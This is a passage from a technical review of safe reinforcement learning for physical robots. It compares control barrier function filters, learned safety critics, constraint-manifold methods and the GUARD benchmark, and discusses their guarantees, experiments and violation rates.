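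The same formula covers states with no safe action, where an ordinary barrier filter has no solution. The penalty is then active for every action, and a large λ makes the filter choose nearly the least harmful one. The chosen action's D exceeds the lowest possible value by at most w²/λ, where w is the greatest distance between any two available actions. Switching to the least harmful action could raise the first term by at most w², so if the excess in D were larger than w²/λ, the switch would lower the total. The bound assumes that the filter minimizes the formula exactly, and it applies to harm as the critic estimates it.

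If the filter were perfect, the theorem of Oh and colleagues from the previous section would apply, and the task policy could earn as much reward as the best safe policy. Zhang and colleagues state that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the deployed robot has no formal guarantee.

#### The braking problem as a test

Their first experiment is similar to the braking example. A simulated point moves along a line with an acceleration between −1 and 1, and its position must also stay between −1 and 1. The reward is highest at −2 and 2, outside the limits, so the best safe behaviour is to go to an edge and stop there. In about a twelfth of the possible starting states, the point is already moving too fast to stop in time.

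Because the correct answer is known, the experiment can distinguish a valid barrier from an invalid one. For starts from which the point can stay safe, the table shows the safety rate and reward. For all other starts, it shows the average overshoot. A reward closer to zero is better.

| Controller | Safe episodes | Reward | Average overshoot when unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated optimum | 100% | −219.4 | 0.150 |
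| Policy trained through a valid barrier | 100% | −219.4 | 0.150 |
| FAITH | 100% | −220.6 | 0.150 |
| Policy trained through a reduced-order barrier, α = 0.5 | 99.95% | −241.4 | 0.151 |
| Policy trained through a reduced-order barrier, α = 3 | 0% | −187.5 | 1.350 |

The reduced-order barrier treats the point as if it could change velocity instantly. With an α of 3, the rule αv ≤ 1 means that full braking is enough only at speeds below 0.33, and the policy learned to approach the edge much too fast to brake in time. It earned the highest reward only because the point ended up outside the limits. An α of 0.5 was almost always safe, but the slow approach lowered the reward. FAITH learned a nearly correct braking distance from data alone. The valid hand-written barrier still did slightly better, so there is no reason to learn a barrier for a robot simple enough that a valid one can be written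 by hand.

Other tests showed that FAITH depends heavily on its training choices. With a quarter of the usual maximum λ, the safety rate fell to 0.01%. Without the runs in which the backup policy took over, the rate averaged 84% and varied widely between training runs. In a Safety Gym task where a car drives in circles, FAITH was safe in every test episode, while every comparison method had violations. Zhang and colleagues chose the safest of three late versions of each policy before testing, so the results don't represent typical policies.

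#### A humanoid near people

The main experiment used a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. It had to walk at a commanded velocity and keep all 31 parts of its body out of protected regions, which stood for the space that people occupy. Zhang and colleagues compared FAITH with a reduced-order filter, which treated the robot as a disc with a radius of 0.4 m and corrected its velocity command:

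| Filter | Safe episodes, walking | Reward, walking | Safe episodes after a push | Reward after a push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Reduced-order, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Reduced-order, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Reduced-order, α = 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 116 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

For ordinary walking, the reduced-order filter with α at 1 was nearly as good as FAITH. It kept 99.71% of 4,096 episodes safe, compared with 99.95% for FAITH, a difference of 12 unsafe episodes to 2, and earned almost the same reward. Zhang and colleagues report the spread between episodes but not between training runs, so another training run could change such a small gap. They also added the reduced-order filter to a policy trained without one, and the experiments in the previous section suggest that a policy trained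 with the filter would have done better.

In the push test, when a push was too strong for the robot to keep its balance without entering the protected region, FAITH let it fall away from the region, a response that a velocity filter cannot represent. A fall did not count as unsafe, since only people needed protection. Falling earned little reward, and FAITH's safety rate was still less than one percentage point above that of the most cautious reduced-order filter. In episodes where every method failed, FAITH's deepest intrusion averaged 0.15 m, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 m for the reduced-order filters and 0.25 m without a filter.

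Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy and filter on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push, the robot regained its balance without touching the boxes. After a strong push, it fell away from them. These tests were demonstrations and did not measure a safety rate, harm, or the effect of sensor noise or delays.

### Looking half a second ahead

FAITH's critic makes predictions about the whole future, which are hard to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) simplifies the task by training a network to predict only whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps. Each recorded state gets the label "safe" if no fall followed within that time. An extra training term, modelled on the barrier condition, discourages the prediction from dropping too fast between safe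 steps.

Several such networks make separate predictions, and their most pessimistic ones determine the safety score. The filter then approximates the effect of a small change in the action by a straight line, which gives a single linear constraint a·u ≥ b. The correction has almost the same closed form as the basic barrier filter:

u = u_p + (b − a·u_p) a / (‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

whenever the proposed action breaks the constraint. Here σ measures how much the networks disagree, and λ is a fixed weight. The added term makes the correction smaller when the networks disagree. This prevents large corrections based on poor predictions, but it also weakens the filter in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most.

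In simulation, Ju and colleagues trained a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, to walk on flat ground. They then tested it on flat and uneven ground, with random errors in its actions or sudden pushes. It completed more episodes with their filter than with PPO alone or with PPO and a learned barrier that looked only one step ahead. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious.

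The method has no formal guarantee, and a short horizon can miss danger even if every prediction is right. A robot approaching a wall at 2 m/s covers only 1 m in the half-second horizon. If it needs 2 m to stop, the critic can label it safe 1.5 m from the wall, when a collision is already certain. Half a second may work better for falls, which develop quickly, than for heavy vehicles. The labels also reflect what the robot did during training, including its mistakes, while FAITH's critic is meant to estimate the best the robot could have done.

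### A barrier built from a backup policy

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use learning in a way that leaves the guarantee intact. They start from a small *base set* of states near a resting point, such as level flight, where an ordinary linear controller provably keeps the robot safe. A backup policy has to bring the robot to this set from elsewhere. For any state, a program simulates the backup policy for a fixed time and calculates

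h = the smaller of (the lowest safety value along the simulated path) and (the base set's own barrier value at the end).

If h is zero or more, the robot has a safe way back. For the robot with weak brakes, the backup policy would be full braking, and the base set would be the states where the robot is standing still. The smallest distance along the simulated path is then the present distance minus the braking distance, so the simulation produces the valid barrier given at the start of this section without anyone deriving it.

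This h is valid under the motors' limits by construction, because the backup policy's action is always available and always meets the condition. The backup policy can therefore be a neural network without a separate proof. A bad backup policy can return to the base set from fewer states, which shrinks the safe set, but the remaining states are still safe. Yun and colleagues train the backup policy with a reward of β^N for reaching the base set safely in N steps, with β below 1, and no reward otherwise. They then train the task policy through a differentiable quadratic program that enforces the barrier.

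The guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, so it covers training as well as deployment. It requires an exact model of the robot, no random disturbances and a certified base set, and the robot must start inside the safe set. The filter must also check the simulated path at closely spaced times and update fast enough.

In one simulated test, a drone with a ten-dimensional state had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 m while staying below a 3 m ceiling. It stayed below the ceiling in all 10,000 test episodes, 1,000 for each of ten training runs. With a learned backup policy, its typical position error was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m with a hand-designed one, because the learned policy could recover from more states near the ceiling. Without the filter, the trained policy broke the limit in every episode. Adding the filter only after training kept the drone safe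 but made its tracking 41 to 45% worse, consistent with the previous section's results on training with a filter. Each decision took 0.62 ms on a graphics processor. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain models and hardware tests to future work.

| Method | Model needed at run time | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (FAITH) | None | None for the learned filter | Simulation, plus demonstrations on a humanoid |
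| Ju and colleagues | None in the main version | None | Simulated four-legged robot |
| Yun and colleagues | Exact, without random disturbances | Safe at all times, for any task policy | Simulated vehicle and drone |

### Where the unsafe data come from

A safety critic has to learn what precedes an accident, and the most direct way is to record accidents. FAITH keeps old unsafe steps in its data so that the critic does not forget them as the policy improves. Ju and colleagues go further and draw a fixed share of every training batch from a separate store of failures. Collecting failures takes only computing time in a simulator, but on a physical robot it would mean causing the damage that the filter is supposed to prevent. Training the critic in simulation avoids that damage, but the critic then learns the simulator's braking distances rather than the robot's. The error bars and observers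 that correct a model do not automatically correct a critic.

A robot could also get warnings from a sensor that labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, so that it learns about a hazard before reaching it. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) assume such a sensor in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, which they tested in simulation, learns a model and a barrier together, samples many possible action sequences and discards those for which the barrier value is likely to fall too fast. They also derive an upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps. The limit depends on κᴷh, where h is the starting barrier value and κ is the fraction of that value the robot must keep, on average, at each step. If κ is 0.99, this term falls to 37% of h after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000,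 when the limit is too close to 1 to be useful. The proof also assumes that the real robot meets the barrier condition, but the program can check this only with the learned model.

He and colleagues present a program that can learn a barrier from the behaviour of a controller already known to be safe. It guarantees safety as long as the learning error stays below a known bound. The program needs neither a model nor a record of crashes, but someone has to supply the safe controller and justify the bound.

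## From 2021: training on physical robots

Researchers can train a safety critic on accidents they deliberately cause with a physical robot. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) did this in *Recovery RL* with the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with expensive, delicate, cable-driven arms. Before the robot started learning its task, they repeatedly steered an arm towards the nearest obstacle and recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which contained a violation.

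Few robots have learned a task in the physical world under a control barrier function or a similarly strict rule. The brushbot trained this way for five minutes in 2018, and Kalaria and colleagues' racing car trained for ten minutes with each method.

### A second policy for emergencies

Recovery RL trains two policies. The task policy learns only from the task's reward, and the recovery policy learns to get the robot out of danger. A safety critic determines which of them controls the robot. FAITH's critic estimates how severe the harm will be if the robot acts as safely as it can. The critic in Recovery RL instead estimates the probability of a violation if the robot carries on as it currently behaves:

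Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. If Q for the proposed action is above a threshold ε, the robot executes the recovery policy's action instead.

The factor γ makes distant violations count for less. For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues set γ to 0.55 and ε to 0.05. A collision certain to happen in k steps then has a Q of 0.55ᵏ, which is 0.0503 for five steps and 0.028 for six. Even a perfect critic would therefore trigger the recovery policy only in the last five steps before a certain collision, or the last three if the collision had a probability of 50%. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but too large a γ raises the estimates over so much of the workspace that safe and unsafe states become hard to tell apart.

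The program stores the proposed action to train the task policy, and the executed action to train the critic and the recovery policy. In a simulated task, the robot rarely succeeded when the task policy was trained on executed actions instead. This result is consistent with the earlier analysis of which action to store.

The surgical robot had to move its instrument tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The policies' only input was small colour images from a camera above the workspace. A separate network detected collisions from the motor currents and joint positions, and each collision ended the episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with an algorithm that ignored safety and with a constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained each of the three algorithms three times.

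Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than either. Its ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method. It still had some violations, which Thananjeyan and colleagues plot without giving totals. They also don't say how long the training took. In a second task, the forbidden region was an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace, where a violation damages nothing. Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations.

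In the obstacle task, no violations happened while the recovery policy was in control, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. Its short horizon may have contributed. In a simulated task where a robot had to pull a block out from among others, more than 95% of violations happened after the recovery policy had taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the robot could not escape it.

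Recovery RL did much worse in the simulated block task without the recorded accidents. The main experiments used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 also worked well. Researchers can choose how and when to cause these accidents, which makes them less risky than unexpected ones during training.

### Turning limits into a surface

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes ATACOM, a method that changes the meaning of the policy's output so that every possible output corresponds to a safe action. It uses neither a recovery policy nor a filter.

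The first step is to turn the inequality h(x) ≥ 0 into an equation. The program adds a *slack variable* μ, which may not be negative, and requires

h(x) − μ = 0.

In the wall example, h is the robot's distance to the wall. Plotted with distance on one axis and μ on the other, the points that satisfy the equation form a straight line. With more state variables, the line becomes a surface, called the *constraint manifold*. A robot that stays on this surface is safe, because h equals a number that is never negative.

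The second step gives the slack variable its own artificial command w, with

dμ/dt = α(μ)w

where α is zero at μ = 0 and grows with μ. The closer μ comes to zero, the more slowly it can change, so it never gets there as long as w is bounded.

To stay on the surface, the distance and the slack must change at the same rate. If the robot drives towards the wall at speed v, the distance falls at rate v, which gives

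v + α(μ)w = 0.

The pairs (v, w) that satisfy this equation point along the surface. They form its *tangent space*, and the policy chooses only where in this space to go. For the wall robot there is a single tangent direction, and a proposed speed u_p leads to the executed speed

v = u_p · α / √(1 + α²).

If α(μ) = 2μ and the robot is 0.3 m from the wall, α is 0.6 and the method multiplies every proposed speed by 0.51. The table compares this with a CBF filter whose constant is also 2 per second.

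| Proposed speed towards the wall | Executed speed, CBF filter | Executed speed, constraint manifold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s | 0.51 m/s |

The filter maps both forbidden proposals to 0.6 m/s, which is the action aliasing described earlier. In this example, the constraint manifold maps every proposal to a different speed. A robot that should dock at 0.4 m/s has to propose 0.78 m/s, and it can find that value in small steps because each change in the proposal changes the reward.

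The method also distorts harmless actions, such as a retreat from the wall, which it would slow by the same factor of 0.51. Liu and colleagues reduce the distortion with an exponential function, α(μ) = e^(βμ) − 1. With β at 10 per metre, the factor is above 0.99 at 30 cm from the wall and 0.54 at 5 cm. The robot then does almost all its slowing in the last few centimetres, which requires a faster control loop.

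In simulation, they tested both functions with several values of β on a point robot that had to get around an obstacle, with 25 training runs each. The robot never hit the obstacle during training, but with the gentlest linear function it was too slow to reach its target in time.

### Drift, errors and moving obstacles

A robot can also move without a command, for example on a slope. The full method therefore has three terms:

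(u, w) = −J⁺ψ − λJ⁺c + B u_p

Here u is the executed action and c = μ − h is the deviation from the surface. ψ is the rate at which c would change without any command, and the matrix J describes how the commands change c. J⁺, the pseudo-inverse of J, gives the smallest command that produces a given change. The columns of B are the tangent directions, and λ is a positive constant.

The first term counteracts the drift. If a sloping floor pushes the wall robot towards the wall at 0.3 m/s, this term takes 0.22 m/s off the command. A proposal of 1.0 m/s then becomes a command of 0.29 m/s, and the robot moves at 0.59 m/s in total. Liu and colleagues apply this correction only when the drift is towards the limit.

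The second term brings the robot back after an error. They prove that a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded violation. For the wall robot, the bound is the size of the unknown drift divided by λ. With a drift of up to 0.05 m/s and a λ of 10 per second, the robot could overshoot by at most 5 mm. The proof assumes continuous control and motors that can execute the required commands.

Meeting that second assumption involves the same problem as building a CBF filter, which is finding a valid h. For robots that control forces rather than velocities, Liu and colleagues include the rate of change of h in the limit, as in the second-derivative method for barriers. They leave the designer to account for motor strength. The robot also can't be at more limits at once than it has independent controls. The method covers only the next step, so a robot can still get trapped between several obstacles.

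If no action satisfies the condition, a plain CBF filter has no solution, while the constraint-manifold formula still gives a compromise. The formula also makes it easy to calculate how the executed action depends on the proposed one, without differentiating through an optimization problem. This saved little time, about 7 minutes in a 5-hour training run.

On a simulated drone with random disturbances, a higher share of training episodes were safe with the constraint manifold than with a CBF filter. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the action changing gradually as the drone approaches a limit. A CBF filter with a smaller α also intervenes earlier, so the difference may depend partly on tuning.

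A robot avoiding moving obstacles needs an estimate of their speed. In one simulation, a robot with a hand-written controller had to get past ten obstacles that circled at up to half its own top speed. It succeeded in all 1,000 episodes when it knew their exact velocities, in 93% when it calculated the velocities from noisy positions, and in only 55% when it treated the obstacles as stationary at each step. A robot near people would have the same difficulty, since it has to estimate their movements from its sensors.

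### A day of air hockey

The physical experiment used a KUKA iiwa, an industrial arm with seven joints. It had to hit an air-hockey puck into the opposite goal without breaking any of 21 limits. Fourteen applied to its joint angles, and the other seven kept the arm from hitting the table or leaving its area. Earlier studies with this method had used physical robots only to run policies that were already trained.

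Liu and colleagues first trained the policy in simulation, because 3 million training steps on the robot would have taken more than 100 hours. The policy scored on 87% of its shots in the simulator but only 12% on the physical table. The arm still hit the puck hard, but small differences between how the arm and puck moved in simulation and on the real table sent shots off target.

The critic had learned its values in the simulator, and they were wrong for the physical robot. If training had simply continued, they would quickly have made the policy worse. The robot therefore played 100 episodes with the policy unchanged, and the program used them to retrain only the critic. Then the program began to update the policy as well, after each episode rather than during play. A second robot arm with a vacuum gripper put the puck back after each shot.

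The robot played 3,000 training episodes in about 24 hours. Every 500 episodes, Liu and colleagues tested the policy on 100 shots. At the first test it was worse than at the start, because the critic was still adjusting to the physical table. After that it improved:

| Controller on the physical robot | Shots that scored | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy from the simulator | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
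| Hand-designed planner | 30% | 1.23 m/s |
| Policy after 3,000 episodes on the robot | 71% | 0.97 m/s |

The improvement is far too large to be due to chance in tests of 100 shots. The trained policy also adapted to its particular table, where uneven airflow through the surface made the puck drift more on the right side. The planner did worse on that side.

The evidence on safety is less complete. Liu and colleagues write that their method ensures safety at every time step, and the largest violation in the test episodes was close to zero, but they do not report how many of the 3,000 training episodes contained a violation. In simulated training with an accurate model, 0.1% of episodes contained one, mainly because the policy chose actions only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands exactly. At that rate, about three of the 3,000 episodes would contain a violation.

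The model's accuracy also matters. In another simulation, the program assumed too high a top speed for the arm. The arm then failed to carry out some commands, and violations increased. Assuming too low a top speed made violations rarer but the shots slower.

### One function for safety and progress

The next two studies also show learned policies on physical robots, but all the learning took place in simulation.

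*Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of robots that stay safe but get stuck. A *Lyapunov function* measures how far a system is from its goal, and a controller that keeps reducing this distance will reach the goal. But combining a Lyapunov function with a separate barrier can create conflicts between the two. In a test of such a combination, a simulated drone often stopped in front of a wall with the target behind it, like the robot behind the pillar.

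Du and colleagues use a single function V instead. It is zero at the goal, below a threshold at safe states, and at or above the threshold at unsafe ones. On average, the policy must reduce V by at least a fixed fraction at each step. A drone that starts where V is below the threshold then moves towards the goal and away from the unsafe states.

Their algorithm, the Lyapunov barrier actor-critic, needs no model of the robot because V is the critic, which learns from recorded steps. Each step adds a penalty that grows with the drone's distance from the goal, and a crash adds 2,000. In their test, a drone that reaches the goal within an episode's 200 steps accumulates a total penalty of less than 800, so a threshold of 2,000 can separate successful flights from crashes.

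The algorithm enforces the decrease in V only on average over the states the drone visits. V can therefore rise at some of them, and nothing corrects the drone's action when it does. After training, the critic also still misclassified a few places at the corner of an obstacle as safe.

The drone trained in a simulator for 2,500 episodes, or at most 14 hours of simulated flight. It violated the limits during training, though less often than with three other model-free methods. The trained policy then controlled a physical Crazyflie 2.0 as it flew past two obstacles from several starting points, at no more than 0.25 m/s along each axis. Du and colleagues report that the policy was better than the other methods' policies at reaching the goal and staying safe, but they give no success or violation counts for the physical flights.

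### Three ways to teach with a barrier

Most learning programs end an episode at the first collision with a single penalty. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, argue that this is unrealistic, because a robot that drives into a tree may stay stuck there and keep damaging itself. In their simulations, both the episode and the penalties continue after a collision.

The robot had to cross an arena 1.5 m wide with one round obstacle. It earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for colliding. It drove at 0.2 m/s, and the policy controlled only its steering. The robot and the obstacle each had a radius of 0.2 m. If the penalty applies at every step while they overlap, driving straight through the obstacle takes 40 steps and loses the robot 400 points, 40 times the reward for reaching the goal.

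Ordinary SAC learned neither to reach the goal nor to avoid the obstacle reliably. Guerrier and colleagues therefore tried three ways of adding a CBF, all of which act only near the obstacle:

- *CBF Filter* replaces the policy's action with the barrier's.
- *CBF Reward* leaves the action alone but penalizes its difference from the barrier's action.
- *CBF Decay* executes a mixture, β times the barrier's action plus 1 − β times the policy's, and reduces β to zero over the course of training.

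The barrier used the distance to the obstacle from a point slightly ahead of the robot's centre. Turning moves this point sideways, so steering affects h immediately. The barrier could also slow the robot down, but it was strongly biased towards steering.

They trained each version ten times for 5 million steps, or nearly six days of simulated driving. With CBF Filter, the robot learned to reach the goal but not to avoid the obstacle, and it drove straight through it when they turned the filter off. The critic had assigned high values to places inside the obstacle because the filter had kept the robot from learning what happens there.

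CBF Reward failed at both parts of the task, reaching the goal and avoiding the obstacle. CBF Decay first learned to reach the goal and later learned to avoid the obstacle. It also learned to leave the obstacle after a collision and continue to the goal.

However, CBF Decay achieves this by gradually giving up safety during training. A mixture of a safe action and an unsafe one can be unsafe. If the barrier limits the wall robot to 0.6 m/s and the policy proposes 1.0 m/s, a β of 0.5 gives 0.8 m/s, which is above the limit. This is acceptable in a simulator, but a physical robot would have no protection in the later part of training.

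Guerrier and colleagues then ran trained policies on a Limo, a small four-wheel robot, with the filter off, and tracked its position with motion capture. Its paths closely matched those in simulation, although the simulation used a much simpler model of the robot. The CBF Filter policy drove through the obstacle in the physical arena as well, so the obstacle was presumably a marked area. These tests support sim-to-real transfer for a slow robot on a flat floor. Guerrier and colleagues leave learning on the physical robot to future work.

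### What was trained where

The table covers these studies and three from earlier sections. It excludes Wang's drone because the drone learned a model of the wind rather than a policy.

| Study and robot | Where the policy learned | Learning time on the robot | What enforced safety | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohnishi and colleagues, brushbot | On the robot | 5 minutes | CBF with a learned model | Some, no count given |
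| Thananjeyan and colleagues, surgical robot | On the robot, after 6,000 recorded steps | Not stated | Safety critic and recovery policy | 649 recorded steps with a violation, then more during learning, without a total |
| Kalaria and colleagues, small racing car | In simulation, then on the robot | 10 minutes per method | CBF with an observer and a learned network | About 2 time steps per trip |
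| Liu and colleagues, air-hockey arm | In simulation, then on the robot | About 24 hours | Constraint manifold | No count given; largest violation in tests close to zero |
| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, small drone | In simulation | None | Model predictive safety filter | 0.22% of steps in the main simulation |
| Du and colleagues, small drone | In simulation | None | Learned critic, without a filter | Some in simulation, fewer than with three other methods |
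| Guerrier and colleagues, four-wheel robot | In simulation | None | CBF as a filter, a penalty or a fading filter | No count given |

None of the four studies in which a physical robot was trained documents a complete training run without violations. The air-hockey experiment, by far the longest, comes closest. In each study, either a brief violation did little harm or the arm moved within a fixed, well-measured workspace.

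### Why most training moved to simulators

Examples of training on a physical robot under a barrier filter are hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026. Yang and colleagues used their filter while training a humanoid in simulation. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) describes a filter for physical robots that acts at run time and leaves training unchanged.

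The main reason is probably that experience is faster and easier to collect in simulation. The air-hockey robot's whole training took 24 hours of experience. Even at real-time speed, the 4,096 simulated humanoids of Yang and colleagues would together collect that much in 21 seconds. Simulated robots also don't need a second robot to reset the task.

In *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots*, Frey, Mattamala and colleagues (2026) describe training entirely in simulation as a widely used way to teach robots to walk and recover from falls. A single policy learns from thousands of hours of simulated experience. Engineers measure how the real motors respond and add that behavior to the simulator. They also vary the simulated physics at random, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of robots that should include the real one. The policy can then often run on the physical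 robot without further training.

The algorithms reinforce this preference. Researchers train most walking policies with PPO, which needs a lot of data. Methods that reuse old data need less and would suit a physical robot better, but Frey and colleagues say they have not yet proved effective for legged robots.

Training on randomly varied physics produces a compromise policy that does not fit any one robot perfectly. This is often good enough for walking, but an air hockey shot depends on the exact moment and angle of contact. The policy trained in simulation mostly failed at air hockey, and a day of training on the real table raised its success rate almost sixfold.

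Some researchers have continued to work on safe learning in the physical world, but they limit expected cost instead of using barriers. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy that is safe but performs poorly. Before each action, their program adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget d, the cautious policy takes over.

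The new policy trains on a learned model of the robot, where an episode ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is then a low estimate of what the cautious policy would still earn, so the new policy benefits from avoiding a takeover whenever it can safely do better than the cautious one. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They also tested the method on a physical robot.

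Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many plausible models of the robot at random and accept a policy only if it meets the cost limit in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to the real robot, the policy is safe on that robot too. If each model has a 1% chance of being close enough, the method needs 299 models for a 95% chance that at least one is. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer models than their theory requires were enough in practice, and their tests included learning on robot hardware.

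Both guarantees limit only an average cost, and both methods need a safe initial policy, which can come from a simulator or earlier recordings. Vignola and colleagues note that this kind of requirement is standard in safe learning, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior knowledge of the robot.

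## 2023: what the GUARD benchmark is and what it measured

The experiments described so far are hard to compare because each group chose its own robot, task and definition of a violation. A benchmark removes these differences by running every algorithm on the same robots and tasks and counting violations the same way.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) at OpenAI released Safety Gym, the best-known benchmark for safe learning, with *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem, and *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* confirms that most research treats safety as a soft constraint of this kind. They also expected training to move from simulators into the real world, where safety matters most, but training for walking robots moved from the real world into simulators.

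Safety Gym came with only three safe-learning algorithms. It had no drones or robot arms, and no tasks such as chasing a moving target. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built GUARD, the Generalized Unified Safe Reinforcement Learning Development Benchmark, to fill these gaps. The Carnegie Mellon University team posted the first version of the paper in May 2023, and the journal version (2024) appeared the following March.

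An unrelated robot-safety system has the same name. *GUARD* (Gaus, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a collision-avoidance method that combines predictive control with estimates of how uncertain the robot's perception is.

### Robots, tasks and hazards

GUARD runs in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tests use nine robots: a simple point robot, a swimming chain of three links, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a four-legged "ant", an arm with three joints, an arm with six joints, and a drone. Some are heavily simplified. The walker's torso stays at a fixed height, so it cannot fall, and the humanoid's arms do not move.

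There are four tasks:

- *Goal*: reach a series of target positions.
- *Push*: push a ball to a series of target positions. The ball can roll away.
- *Chase*: stay close to several targets that move away.
- *Defense*: keep moving targets out of a protected circle.

Each test has eight danger zones, which are circles on the ground or spheres in the air. In half of the tests the zones stay still, and Zhao and colleagues call them *hazards*. In the other half they drift towards the robot and stop at a set distance from it, and these are called *ghosts*. A robot can pass through a hazard unharmed but incurs a cost for being there.

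GUARD's four tasks, nine robots and two kinds of danger zone, hazards and ghosts, make 72 test suites. Zhao and colleagues report results for 45 of them, covering all 36 suites with hazards and the nine Goal suites with ghosts. Every result is an average over two training runs. Most robots trained for 6 million steps, which took about seven hours, while the ant and the walker trained for 30 million.

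### The eight algorithms

All eight algorithms build on TRPO, which RL-CBF also used, and their networks are the same size. Differences in the results should therefore come from how each algorithm handles the cost.

| Algorithm | Group | What it does about the cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Unconstrained baseline | Ignores it |
| CPO | Policy optimization | Looks for a better policy only among nearby ones whose predicted cost is within the limit |
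| PCPO | Policy optimization | Improves the reward first, then moves the policy back to the nearest one within the limit |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Lagrangian | Subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, and raises λ while the cost is over the limit |
| TRPO-FAC | Lagrangian | Does the same, but a network chooses a separate λ for each state |
| TRPO-IPO | Lagrangian | Adds a logarithm that drops steeply as the average cost nears the limit |
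| Safety Layer | Safety layer | Corrects each action using a learned linear model of the cost |
| USL | Safety layer | Corrects each action in small steps that lower its estimated future cost |

TRPO-IPO uses a logarithmic barrier function of the form log(d − J_C)/t, where J_C is the average cost of a whole policy, d is the limit on that cost, and t is a constant. Unlike a control barrier function, it does not check individual actions.

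GUARD includes only model-free algorithms, which Zhao and colleagues chose because they rely on fewer assumptions. This excludes the usual CBF filter, which needs a model of how actions change h, and would also exclude the later method of Wendl and colleagues, which learns a model of the robot. A barrier learned without a model could have qualified, but GUARD has none. Zhao and colleagues report no tests on physical robots. They plan to add more realistic robot models to make the algorithms easier to use on physical robots.

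### The Safety Layer beside the CBF filter

The algorithm in GUARD closest to a CBF filter is the Safety Layer. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed it at the Technion and Google DeepMind for machines such as robots and data-centre cooling systems. It keeps a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, below a limit C. A neural network takes the state s and outputs a vector w(s), which describes how the action u changes c in one step:

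c(s′) ≈ c(s) + w(s)·u

The layer then solves

minimize ‖u − u_p‖² subject to c(s) + w(s)·u ≤ C

where u_p is the proposed action. If only one limit matters at a time, the solution is

u = u_p − max{ 0, (c(s) + w(s)·u_p − C) / ‖w(s)‖² } w(s).

This quadratic program differs from the one in the CBF filter only in its constraint, and it has the same kind of closed-form solution. To compare the two constraints, let h = C − c, so that h ≥ 0 where the machine is safe.

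| | CBF filter | Safety Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | a·u ≥ b | −w(s)·u ≥ −h |
| Effect of the action on h | From a model of the robot | From a network trained on recorded steps |
| Change in h without any action | Included in b | Left out |
| Share of h that one step may use up | αΔt, normally well below 1 | All of it |
| Guarantee | Forward invariance, if the model is correct and a permitted action always exists | None |

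The layer's constraint only requires the predicted h to be at least zero after the next step, which is the discrete-time barrier condition h(s′) ≥ ρh(s) with ρ set to zero. At 0.3 m from the wall, with a step of 0.1 s, a CBF filter with α at 2 per second allows the robot to approach at up to 0.6 m/s, while the layer allows up to 3 m/s. The layer's constraint is safe for a robot that can stop instantly, as long as the learned model is accurate.

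It is not safe for a robot that needs time to brake, and the missing term makes this worse. Suppose the action is an acceleration, and the robot is coasting towards the wall at 1.0 m/s with a proposed acceleration of zero. The formula then predicts that c will not change, so the layer lets the robot coast until it has crossed the limit. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limit slightly inside the true boundary, which left some distance for the layer to correct the robot's motion.

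They tested the layer in four simulated tasks. In two, the program set the velocity of a ball in a box, and in the other two it controlled the thrust of a spaceship between walls. They trained each method ten times per task and ran a test episode after every training episode. With the layer, no test episode contained a violation. When they instead penalized the program for coming near a boundary, many violations remained at each of the six penalty distances they tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the version with the layer learned to reach the target.

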